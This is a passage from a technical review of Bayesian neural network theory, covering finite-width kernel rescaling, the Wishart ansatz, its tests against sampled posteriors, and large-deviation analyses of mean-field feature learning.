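The first two terms measure how unlikely q is under the prior, and the bracket measures how badly the kernel qK explains the labels. At zero temperature, the minimum solves the quadratic equation from the linear case:

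q² − (1 − P/N)q − (P/N)ν = 0

For 200 units, 400 examples and a label ratio of ν = 2, the solution is q = 1.56. Moving q from 1 to 1.56 lowers the log prior density by about 12 but raises the log evidence by about 55.

At zero temperature, q affects only the predictive variance, as in a linear network. A finite network should therefore have a lower average test error than its infinite-width limit if ν < 1, and a higher one if ν > 1. Pacelli and colleagues tested this with Langevin sampling at T = 0.001, using networks with the error function (Erf) as their activation function. The networks classified zeros and ones from MNIST, or cars and planes from CIFAR-10. As predicted, test error rose with width when ν < 1 and fell when ν > 1.

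The theory also predicts that shrinking the last layer's prior variance lowers the test error at every width. The labels partly offset this reduction in variance. If P = N and ν = 1, dividing the prior variance by 100 raises ν to 100 and q to 10, so the predictive variance falls by a factor of only 10, compared with 100 in a Gaussian process. The experiments agreed with the predicted direction, and the best accuracy on cars and planes, 86% with 3,000 examples, came from a last-layer variance of 1/1,000.

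Pacelli and colleagues also link their formula to Student-t processes. As in the linear case, this is mistaken, because the formula has the form of a Student-t density only as a function of the auxiliary variables v.

### The conjectured step

Everything above is exact except the claim that g_j is Gaussian. The terms φ(h_j(x_μ)) summed in g_j depend on one another because they share the weights of unit j, so the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. Theorems by Breuer and Major, and later by Bardet and Surgailis, extend it to such sums if the inputs are weakly correlated. Specifically, for each input, the sum of |correlation|^R over all the other inputs must stay bounded, where R is the lowest degree in the activation function's expansion in Hermite polynomials.

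For ReLU and Erf, R = 1. Random Gaussian inputs have correlations of about 1/√N₀, so the sum is about P/√N₀. The theorem therefore guarantees the result only when P is of order √N₀, which is 28 for images of 784 pixels. Pacelli and colleagues consider this restriction too pessimistic. It is unnecessary in the linear case, and for one quadratic activation function with R = 1 they derive the same formula directly, with P proportional to N₀.

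The claim is also false for some vectors v. If v has only one nonzero entry, g_j is a multiple of a single activation, which is not Gaussian. For ReLU, the relative variance of vᵀΦv is then 5/N instead of the 2/N that the formula implies. The derivation assumes that such vectors contribute negligibly to the integral over p. With that assumption, Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that their one-hidden-layer result is exact in the proportional limit.

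### A heuristic for deep ReLU networks

Li and Sompolinsky had already tried to extend their deep linear solution to deeper ReLU networks by replacing its kernel with the ReLU NNGP kernel. They did this because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so rescaling the input affects ReLU and linear kernels in the same way. They did not derive the substitution, and were surprised at how well its predictions matched simulations of networks with modest depth and widths that were not too small. Baglioni and colleagues put the range of agreement at about 100 training examples and fewer than five layers.

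Pacelli and colleagues extended their own calculation to deep networks by working upwards from the inputs. Write F for the map that takes a kernel through one infinitely wide layer. Each layer then contributes a scalar inside the recursion:

K^(ℓ+1) = q_ℓ · F(K^(ℓ))

This requires a further approximation, which ignores the dependence between units in the same layer. For ReLU, F(aK) = a·F(K), so all the scalars factor out and the equations reduce to the heuristic. For the sign activation function, F(aK) = F(K), so the lower scalars have no effect on the predictions and the network behaves like one with a single hidden layer.

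The label ratio ν now depends on depth, because the kernel K does. In ReLU networks, ν grows without limit as layers are added, because K gets closer to singular. In tests with 100 examples and 1,000 units per layer, finite ReLU networks beat the infinite-width prediction only on MNIST and only with fewer than three hidden layers, where ν was below 1.

Pacelli and colleagues found that each scalar tends to 1 in very deep ReLU networks. But the product of all L scalars multiplies the kernel, and this product approaches ν, as in linear networks. The paper's conclusion that the predictions return to those of the infinite-width kernel therefore does not follow.

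### The equivalent Wishart ansatz

The kernels of a linear network follow a Wishart distribution. Baglioni and colleagues assume that in a nonlinear network, the effect of each layer's fluctuations on the output kernel is still approximately Wishart. This is an ansatz, an assumption adopted because it makes a problem solvable.

Let Φ^(ℓ) be the random kernel of the inputs to layer ℓ, so that Φ^(L+1) is the output kernel Φ. Given Φ^(ℓ), the mean of Φ^(ℓ+1) is F(Φ^(ℓ)). The ansatz is to pass Φ^(ℓ+1) through the remaining L − ℓ layers as if they were infinitely wide, and treat the result as a Wishart matrix with N degrees of freedom and mean F^(L−ℓ+1)(Φ^(ℓ)), where F^(k) means F applied k times. This ignores shifts of order 1/N in the mean.

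For a Wishart matrix W and any fixed v, the ratio of vᵀWv to its mean is the average of N squared standard Gaussians, whatever v is. We can therefore remove the layers one at a time, starting from the top:

vᵀΦv = q_L · vᵀF(Φ^(L))v = q_L q_(L−1) · vᵀF²(Φ^(L−1))v = … = q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_L · vᵀKv

The L scalars are independent under the prior, and the effective action becomes

S = Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ − log q_ℓ) + (1/N)·[ log det(sK_D + T·I) + y·(sK_D + T·I)⁻¹y ], with s = q_1 ⋯ q_L

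When the widths are equal, the scalars are all equal at the minimum, so we only need to search over one number. The predictions are those of a Gaussian process with kernel sK. This takes very little computation apart from building the kernel matrix and solving the usual linear systems.

For ReLU, the result is again the heuristic of Li and Sompolinsky. For other activation functions, it differs from the nested theory because here all the scalars multiply the final kernel. For a sign network with three hidden layers of 200 units, 400 noiseless examples and ν = 2, the ansatz gives s = 1.80, while the nested theory gives 1.56. The sampling tests of Baglioni and colleagues do not include sign networks, so they do not settle this disagreement.

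The saddle-point calculation also assumes that the data terms converge as P grows at fixed P/N. This is doubtful for real images without label noise. For cars and planes with a one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, Baglioni and colleagues found that ν grows as about P^0.3, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the dataset. The problem disappears if we assume some label noise, because the noise limits the influence of the kernel's smallest eigenvalues.

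### Activations with a nonzero mean

ReLU activations are never negative, so g_j generally has a nonzero mean. Pacelli and colleagues therefore argued that the ReLU heuristic needed a correction. Baglioni and colleagues argue that the correction disappears in the proportional limit. The nonzero mean gives K one very large eigenvalue, of order P, along the vector m of mean activations. The mean matters only for p with a sizeable component along m, and the Gaussian factor in the integral suppresses those p. Baglioni and colleagues saw small differences between the two theories only at about P = 50.

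For the same reason, the ansatz can still work when it is wrong in one direction. Suppose every pair of inputs has correlation 0.5, and let v weight all inputs equally. In an Erf network, the ratio vᵀΦv/vᵀKv then has an upper limit because the activations are bounded, whereas for a Wishart matrix it can take any positive value. But this direction contributes only about log P to the log evidence, while the other P − 1 directions contribute an amount proportional to P. Sampled networks with 500 such examples, all labelled 1, agreed well with the theory over a range of widths and depths.

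### Testing the prior far from its centre

Because the posterior value of s can lie deep in the tail of its prior, the ansatz has to describe rare kernels well. It predicts that the probability of a given s falls as exp(−N·I(s)), with

I(s) = (L/2)·( s^(1/L) − 1 − log s^(1/L) )

For three hidden layers of 500 units, the factor for s = 2 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so direct sampling would almost never produce such a network. Baglioni and colleagues instead multiplied the prior density by a power of s, which makes large or small values of s typical. They sampled this altered prior with the pCN algorithm, increasing the power in small steps, which let them reconstruct I(s).

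They did this for randomly chosen directions v, with P/N = 1 and up to 500 examples. As predicted, the measured curves rose steeply below s = 1 and slowly above it, while a Gaussian approximation to the fluctuations of s was far off on both sides. Agreement was close for Erf networks, although in deeper ones on image data, large values of s were somewhat rarer than predicted. ReLU networks deviated more, with both very small and very large values more common than predicted, and the errors grew with depth.

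### Comparison with sampled posteriors

The main tests compare the predicted training and test errors with those measured in long Markov chain runs. Baglioni and colleagues used 200 units per layer, T = 0.1, up to 500 training examples, and depths up to about ten. Some other experiments used 1,000 examples. The three tasks were telling zeros from ones, telling cars from planes, and fitting a linear function of random Gaussian inputs in 300 dimensions. Baglioni and colleagues sampled with Langevin dynamics for around 10 million steps per run and checked many of the results with the No-U-Turn Sampler.

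They summarise the agreement with a modified R², which compares the ansatz's squared error with that of the infinite-width theory, rather than with that of predicting the mean of the data as the usual R² does. Both are computed from relative errors. A value of 1 means the ansatz explains all of the difference between finite and infinite width, and 0 means it does no better than the NNGP.

| Activation and data | R², training error | R², test error |
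|---|---|---|
| Erf, MNIST | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Erf, CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.955 |
| ReLU, Gaussian inputs | 0.992 | 0.914 |
| Erf, average of three datasets | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| ReLU, average of three datasets | 0.978 | 0.970 |

R² is computed from squared errors, so the remaining errors are larger than the table might suggest. The typical error is 3% of the infinite-width theory's error when R² is 0.999, and 29% when R² is 0.914. The results are still impressive for a theory with one fitted number per layer, because none of these numbers were adjusted to match the sampled networks.

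With ReLU and Gaussian inputs, the finite network's test error crossed the infinite-width prediction at about three layers, and the ansatz reproduced the crossing. The first-order correction is LP/N times a coefficient that contains ν − 1, which changes with depth and can change sign. Baglioni and colleagues treat this coefficient as constant, so they take the crossing as proof that the effect is beyond first-order theory. The size of the expansion parameter is a better argument for their conclusion, because with 500 examples LP/N is 2.5 for one hidden layer and 25 for ten.

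### Several outputs and convolutions

For a network with M outputs, each scalar becomes an M × M matrix, as in the linear case. Baglioni and colleagues tested this on the ten classes of FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 500 examples and 250 units per layer. The predicted test error was within 5% of the sampled error for one to five hidden layers. They also used a classification likelihood, applying the Laplace approximation to the outputs with the kernel held fixed. As depth increased from one to five layers, training accuracy rose from 93% to over 99% and test accuracy fell from 75% to 73.5%, and the theory captured both trends.

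In convolutional networks, larger matrices again change the kernel's shape by weighting pairs of paths through the image positions. The labels therefore affect the mean prediction even at low temperature. The theory predicted much of the resulting shift on individual images, but overestimated many shifts in a ten-class task.

The larger number of variables makes the saddle-point method less reliable. One linear convolutional network with ten classes needed 756 numbers to describe the kernel but had only 500 training examples. The Wishart distributions are exact for this network, yet the sampled variances changed more than predicted. Baglioni and colleagues attribute the error to the saddle-point step because sampling the outputs instead of using the Laplace approximation did not remove it.

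### Two kinds of failure

The ansatz fails in two ways when both depth and P/N are large. In the first, the predictions gradually drift away from the sampled values. With Gaussian inputs and P/N = 2.5, this happens beyond about three layers, while agreement at one layer remains very good. For Erf networks, the predicted test error was never off by more than 5–8%. At the same P/N, Baglioni and colleagues saw no drift on the two image datasets at T = 0.1. They suggest that the drift occurs because small errors accumulate from layer to layer, or because the true kernel fluctuates more in some directions than in others.

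The second failure appears abruptly as depth increases. ReLU networks trained on cars and planes at T = 0.01 and P/N = 2.5 followed the theory up to five layers, but from six layers on, both training and test error dropped well below the prediction. The drop became sharper as N and P increased together, so it is not a small-network effect that disappears in the proportional limit. Four samplers that explore the weights differently gave consistent results, including three whose acceptance tests remove the error from finite step sizes.

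Before the drop, the chains stayed on the misleading plateau described earlier, where training and test errors matched the theory. The No-U-Turn Sampler left it after a few hundred iterations. The usual analysis of correlations within a chain did not reveal that the plateau was temporary, because both the plateau and the later state looked like equilibrium. Chains moved from the plateau to the lower errors but never back.

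The simplest reading is that the ansatz describes a metastable state, which lasts a long time but has less posterior probability than the state that replaces it. Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism that would explain the transition. The transition weakens the evidence from other deep networks with many examples, because agreement between the theory and a chain could mean only that the chain has not left the plateau yet.

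### Theories that keep the whole kernel

Multiplying a kernel by a scalar changes its overall size but not the relative similarities between inputs. Another family of theories therefore treats every entry of each layer's P × P kernel as an unknown. Inbar Seroussi, Gadi Naveh and Zohar Ringel published one such theory in 2023, and Kirsten Fischer and colleagues published another in 2024. Fischer and colleagues approximate the distribution of each layer's kernel as Gaussian, which gives L coupled matrix equations. Each layer's prior depends on the kernel of the layer below, and the labels influence the layer through the layers above, so all the equations have to be solved together.

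This approach can describe how inputs with the same label become more alike inside the network, but it does not simplify the problem much when P is as large as N. With five hidden layers of 1,000 units and 1,000 examples, the kernels have 2.5 million distinct entries, compared with 4 million weights between the hidden layers. The ansatz has five unknowns for the same network. Baglioni and colleagues call the matrix theories successful but report serious difficulty solving them numerically. They say earlier work of this kind covered two to four hidden layers. In 2025, Noa Rubin and colleagues showed that for one hidden layer, the unknown matrices can be replaced by P numbers, the differences between the labels and the mean outputs.

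Baglioni and colleagues do not run the two approaches on the same networks, so their paper does not show how much accuracy the extra unknowns add. Their results do limit the possible gain, though. If one scalar per layer already accounts for most of the finite-width effect on the errors, a more detailed kernel can explain little more, at least at moderate depth. They recommend using the ansatz as a baseline, because a matrix theory may beat the infinite-width prediction only through a change of scale. The matrix theories have a clearer advantage in describing hidden representations, and in networks with scaled-down outputs, where those representations change strongly even at infinite width.

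### When a deep network reduces to a linear model

Francesco Camilli, Daria Tieplova and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for random data, a deep network learning from a random "teacher" network of the same architecture predicts no better than a suitable generalised linear model when the widths, the input dimension and the number of examples all grow in proportion. According to Baglioni and colleagues, the bound on the error of reducing the network to this model grows as L/√N, because removing each layer adds error.

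The infinite-width kernel shows why random inputs have this effect. For one ReLU layer with c = 2 and inputs of equal length, expanding the kernel in the correlation ρ between two inputs gives

K = 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/2π + …

Two random inputs with 784 components have a correlation of about 0.036. The linear term is then 0.018 and the quadratic term only 0.0002, so the kernel between two different inputs is almost a constant plus a linear kernel. But an input's covariance with itself is 1, and the constant and linear terms add up to only 0.82. The remaining 0.18 appears only on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as label noise does. The nonlinear part of the network therefore acts like extra noise in a linear regression.

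Real images are much more alike than random vectors. At ρ = 0.9, the kernel's constant and linear terms sum to 0.77, but the full kernel is 0.91, so the nonlinear terms carry information about which images are close together. Images also vary mainly along a limited number of directions, which does not grow with the dataset, unlike the input dimension in the theorem. Their labels also do not come from a random network with the same architecture. A deep network can therefore be far from a linear model on real images even when P is close to N.

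This implies that in fully connected networks with one output, the labels mostly adjust the kernel's scale when P is comparable to N. The Wishart ansatz is still not a theory of linear models, because it keeps the full nonlinear kernel K. Learning more specific features may take far more data. Baglioni and colleagues cite work on random teachers in which a network learns the teacher's individual features only when P grows in proportion to N². For 200 units per layer, that means tens of thousands of examples instead of hundreds.

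## Infinite width with feature learning: the posterior as an optimisation problem

A fully connected network can learn features from a small dataset, even at infinite width, if we scale down its output. Divide the output by a further √N, so that

f(x) = (1/√N) w·φ(h_L(x))

where each entry of w still has prior variance c/N. The output is now an average over hidden units. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) recount in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, this mean-field scaling first appeared around 2018 in work on training networks with one hidden layer. The weights have to change more during training to fit the same labels, because each of them contributes less to the output.

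Under this scaling, the output has variance Φ/N given the random kernel Φ, so the prior concentrates on the zero function. With label noise of fixed variance, the posterior would also concentrate there, because the log-likelihood would be of order 1 while the log-probability of a good fit under the prior is of order −N. We therefore set the label noise variance to T/N, which makes the likelihood proportional to exp[−(N/2T) Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))²].

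We get the same posterior if we keep the earlier network and noise but multiply the labels by √N. The label ratio ν then grows in proportion to N. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the labels changed the output scale by about (P/N)(ν − 1), so this change no longer vanishes as the network widens.

### Rate functions

Fitting ordinary labels now requires an event whose prior probability falls exponentially with N. Large deviation theory describes such events. A random quantity X_N has rate function I if, for large N,

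Prob(X_N in A) ≈ exp( −N · min_A I )

where the minimum runs over the values in the set A. The approximation ignores factors that change more slowly than exponentially. I is zero at the typical value of X_N and positive for values that are exponentially rare. (The exact definition bounds the probability from below for open sets and from above for closed ones.)

Two rules make rate functions useful for conditioning. Multiplying a density by exp(−N·ℓ(x)) and renormalising adds ℓ to the rate function, up to a constant. To eliminate an unwanted variable, one minimises the rate function over it instead of integrating the density over it.

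With the ordinary scaling and fixed noise, the likelihood does not change exponentially with N, so it adds nothing to the rate function. Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026), in *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks*, prove that the kernel has the same rate function under the posterior as under the prior in this case. They interpret this as a sign of "laziness", the usual term for infinite-width limits in which the features do not change.

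### Loss plus rate for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the kernel on the training inputs and x₀ is an average of N independent matrices c·φφᵀ, where φ is the vector of one unit's activations on those inputs. Cramér's theorem gives the rate function of such an average:

I(κ) = max_Λ { tr(Λκ) − log E[exp(c·φ·Λφ)] }

The maximum is over symmetric matrices Λ. The maximising Λ reweights the distribution of a hidden unit so that c·φφᵀ has average κ, and I(κ) is the resulting decrease in log probability per unit. I(κ) is zero when κ equals the NNGP kernel K.

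Given κ, the outputs f are Gaussian with covariance κ/N, which costs ½ f·κ⁻¹f. Conditioning on the labels adds the loss, so the posterior rate function is, up to a constant, the minimum over κ of

|y − f_D|²/2T + ½ f·κ⁻¹f + I(κ)

As N grows, the posterior concentrates on the outputs and kernel that minimise this sum. They are the least improbable way of fitting the data, and T sets how closely the outputs must fit.

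For a fixed κ, the best f is the Gaussian-process prediction with kernel κ. Substituting it leaves a problem for the kernel alone:

minimise I(κ) + ½ y·(κ_D + T·I)⁻¹y

The I inside the inverse is the identity matrix. GP regression omits this step because it fixes κ = K in advance. The extra √N would not change a Gaussian process's predicted mean, so any difference between that mean and the network's must come from the choice of kernel.

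Consider a linear network with one hidden layer, one training input with K = 1 and the exact label y = 2. The rate function is I(κ) = ½(κ − 1 − log κ), and the objective to minimise is I(κ) + 2/κ. The objective is 2 if the kernel stays at κ = 1, and reaches its minimum of 1.09 at κ = 2.56. With 100 hidden units, the probability of fitting the label is about e^(−109), compared with e^(−200) for the fixed kernel. The network is more likely to fit the label through unusual weights in both layers than through unusual last-layer weights alone.

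The standard deviation of the posterior predictive shrinks as 1/√N, so an infinitely wide network makes a single prediction with no uncertainty. At finite width, the curvature of the rate function around its minimum gives an estimate of the variance.

### A test on six training points

Katerina Papagiannouli, Dario Trevisan and Giuseppe Pio Zito derive this variational formula for networks of any fixed depth in *Beyond NNGP*, published in February 2026. They also prove that the selected kernel differs from K whenever the labels are not all zero. This is because I is flat at K, while the data term has slope −½ααᵀ there, where α = (K_D + T·I)⁻¹y. Moving the kernel slightly towards ααᵀ therefore reduces the total.

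For deep linear networks with one input, they derive an explicit rate function for the kernel, which has the same form as I(s) in the previous section. They show that the rate function for the output y grows only as |y|^(2/(L+1)) when y is large, compared with y² for a Gaussian process. With three hidden layers, its value in the example above falls from 1.09 to 0.66.

Their solver adjusts κ by gradient descent in an outer loop. For each κ, an inner loop finds the best Λ by gradient methods. Writing κ as a triangular matrix times its transpose keeps it a valid covariance matrix.

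The experiments used one hidden layer and six training points from a step function, with inputs from −3 to 2. They checked the prior by sampling 10 million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256. The rate estimated from the probabilities of large outputs approached the predicted rate as the width grew. But 10 million samples can only reveal events with a rate below about 16/N, which is 0.5 at N = 32 and 0.06 at N = 256, so the test covers less of the rate curve for wider networks.

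To check the posterior, they sampled ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and recorded the output at x = 5, a point they chose because the two theories differ more there.

| Scaling | Mean output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 1.936 | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | 1.879 | 1.977 |

The mean-field samples clustered around the predicted minimum. The tenfold difference in spread is weak evidence for kernel selection, because the change of scale alone would reduce the spread of 1.977 by a factor of √128, to 0.175. The means differ by only 0.057, and estimating the second mean that precisely would take about 1,200 independent samples. The experiment shows that the formula can be computed and is accurate at moderate width, but it does not show a large practical difference from GP regression.

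### Adaptive kernels in deeper networks

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, had derived the same minimisation problem with the saddle-point method and applied it to real images. They divide the output by γ√N instead of √N and use noise of variance T/(γ²N), so γ sets the strength of feature learning. As γ goes to zero, the theory reduces to the NNGP.

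Let κ_ℓ be the kernel that layer ℓ's activations produce on the training inputs, with κ_0 = x·x′/N₀. Each layer has its own cost I(κ_ℓ|κ_(ℓ−1)), given by the formula above with the unit's inputs u drawn from a Gaussian with covariance κ_(ℓ−1). The problem is to minimise

Σ_ℓ I(κ_ℓ|κ_(ℓ−1)) + (γ²/2) y·(κ_L + T·I)⁻¹y

Each cost contains a maximum over a matrix Λ_ℓ, so this is a min-max problem. At the solution, the inputs to a unit in layer ℓ have the density

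p_ℓ(u) ∝ exp[ −½ u·κ_(ℓ−1)⁻¹u + c·φ(u)·Λ_ℓφ(u) ]

and the unknown matrices satisfy

κ_ℓ = c·E_ℓ[φ(u)φ(u)ᵀ]

Λ_L = (γ²/2)·ααᵀ, with α = (κ_L + T·I)⁻¹y

Λ_ℓ = ½·( κ_ℓ⁻¹ E_(ℓ+1)[uuᵀ] κ_ℓ⁻¹ − κ_ℓ⁻¹ ), for ℓ < L

where E_ℓ is the average under p_ℓ. The first equation is the NNGP recursion with a non-Gaussian density for u. The matrices Λ_ℓ carry information about the labels back from the output towards the input, as *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) also describes.

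T·α is the vector of remaining errors, y − f_D, so in the last layer the labels lead the density to give more weight to hidden units whose activations line up with these errors, since such units would help to reduce them.

Lauditi and colleagues solve the equations as follows:

1. Start with the NNGP kernels and set every Λ_ℓ to zero.
2. Hold the kernels fixed and improve the Λ_ℓ by gradient ascent, estimating the averages by importance sampling (drawing from a simpler density and reweighting).
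3. Take a gradient step on the kernels, and return to step 2 until they stop changing.
4. For each new input x₀, compute its covariances k with the training inputs and predict k·(κ_L + T·I)⁻¹y.

The labels do not directly affect the hidden units' values at a new input, so the same solution can be used for every test point. The final step is ordinary kernel regression, but with a kernel that depends on the labels.

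In linear networks, p_ℓ stays Gaussian and no sampling is needed. If the training inputs are orthogonal with K_D equal to the identity, and the label vector has length 1, each kernel grows only in the direction of the labels. Its size in that direction is r^ℓ, where r solves

r = 1 + γ²r^L/(T + r^L)²

For γ = 2 and T = 0, the last kernel has size 2.56 along the labels with one hidden layer, 5.35 with three and 11.3 with eight, compared with 1 in every other direction. Despite this large change, the linear network's mean prediction with exact labels is still k·K_D⁻¹y, as in the earlier sections. In an earlier paper on deep linear networks, Bassetti and colleagues avoided working with P × P kernels by proving a large deviation principle for the posterior of the small Wishart matrices that describe the outputs.

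For nonlinear networks, Lauditi and colleagues found that the predictor's test errors closely matched those of networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, trained to tell cars from planes. With γ = 0.3, the adaptive kernel beat the NNGP kernel except over a narrow range of small dataset sizes, where it overfitted. Feature learning does not always help in ordinary training either. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks did better when they learned features.

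The test on deeper networks was easier to pass. For a ReLU network with L = 5 and 1,000 images, Lauditi and colleagues started the solver from slightly perturbed versions of the trained network's kernels. The solver returned to kernels close to the measured ones, which shows that the network had reached a stable solution of the equations. The test does not show that the solver would find this solution if it started from the NNGP kernels.

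### What can the mean-field limit learn?

An infinitely wide network might learn functions that no network of realistic size could. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, rule this out for a broad class of problems. Their inputs are strings of N₀ signs, each +1 or −1, and a target y assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the 2^N₀ strings. They measure a target's complexity by its reduced entropy

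s(y, ε) = limsup −(1/N)·log Prob( mean squared error ≤ ε ), as N → ∞

where the error is an average over all 2^N₀ inputs and the probability is under the prior. This is the cost per hidden unit of fitting the target to accuracy ε. In the one-example case above, the corresponding cost for a nearly exact fit was 1.09. The reduced entropy is finite for every target, but for some it may be exponentially large in N₀.

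The theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each N₀, and networks of fixed depth. It says that the following conditions are equivalent, where "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of N₀:

- The infinitely wide posterior learns the targets from polynomially many random examples.
- The posterior of a network of polynomial width does so.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the targets with vanishing error.
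- The reduced entropy is polynomial.

The activation function must be bounded, free of sudden jumps in value and not a polynomial. This includes tanh but excludes ReLU.

To compress a wide network into a narrow one, Vaintrob and Hänni split each layer's kernel into directions with large and small eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so at most 1/λ of them can exceed a cutoff λ. They keep a polynomial number of units, preserve those units' behaviour in the directions with large eigenvalues, and redraw their behaviour in the other directions from the prior. The resulting network nearly agrees with the infinite one on every input, not just on average.

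To go the other way, they replace each unit of a small network with many near-copies. Only a polynomial number of weight combinations per unit need special values, and the rest can follow the prior, so the penalty per unit for departing from the prior is polynomial. The learned functions lie close to a fixed class of small networks, and a polynomial number of examples is enough to estimate the error of every network in that class at once, which gives the bound on the number of examples.

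The result makes the mean-field limit a better model of real networks than the NNGP. A small network can easily compute a parity function, which reports whether a chosen group of inputs contains an even number of −1s. Vaintrob and Hänni cite proofs that fixed-kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities. The mean-field posterior needs only polynomially many, and it does not need unlimited hidden units to learn them.

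This agreement is coarse. The exponents grow with depth, and a bound such as N₀¹⁰ is 10²⁰ for 100 inputs. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim practical constants, and they leave widths between polynomial and infinite to a companion paper. They take the mean-field description of the limit from earlier work.

The theorem bounds the number of examples, not the computing time. It assumes that we can average over the posterior, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that a training algorithm finds it. For some targets, probably no algorithm can do so in a reasonable time. Cryptographers have designed functions that small networks can compute but that, if the designs are secure, no fast algorithm can learn from examples. Averaging over the mean-field posterior would be enough to learn these functions from polynomially many examples, so no fast algorithm could sample from it.

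### Solving the minimisation

Even for ordinary datasets, the minimisation is hard because the objective can have several local minima. This happens even in a linear network with three hidden layers and one training input, for example with prior variance K = 0.01 and T = 1. For the label y = 3.5, the lowest minimum is at κ = 0.018, where the network predicts 0.06 at the training input, and a second, slightly higher minimum is at κ = 0.55. For y = 3.7, the minimum with the larger κ is the lowest. It is now at κ = 0.85, and the prediction jumps to 1.70.

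Gradient descent that starts from the NNGP kernel would miss this jump and stop at the nearby local minimum, κ = 0.020. With 100 hidden units, that solution is about e¹⁸ times less probable than the best one. Lauditi and colleagues mention research that uses related methods to explain sharp transitions in trained networks. Vaintrob and Hänni allow for limits that are mixtures of several solutions.

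The problem also grows quickly with the dataset. For 60,000 examples, a single kernel has 1.8 billion distinct entries, and each layer adds a matrix Λ_ℓ of the same size. With one hidden layer there are again only P unknowns (here the vector α), but we still have to average over a P-dimensional non-Gaussian density.

Importance sampling can fail even when P = 1. In the linear example with y = 2, samples from the original Gaussian have weights with infinite variance, as they do for any exact label above √2. A better sampling density would avoid this, but it has to change with the kernels. Lauditi and colleagues leave faster solvers to future work.

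More data also makes the theory less accurate at a given width. The minimisation keeps only terms of order N, so it omits the log-determinant in the evidence, which is of order P. For a linear network with one hidden layer of 200 units and y·K_D⁻¹y = 4, the limit gives an output scale of 2.56 for any P. With 100 examples, the large-size equation from the section on linear networks gives 2.27. When P is comparable to N, we would have to keep both the determinant and the full kernel, as the matrix theories in the previous section do.
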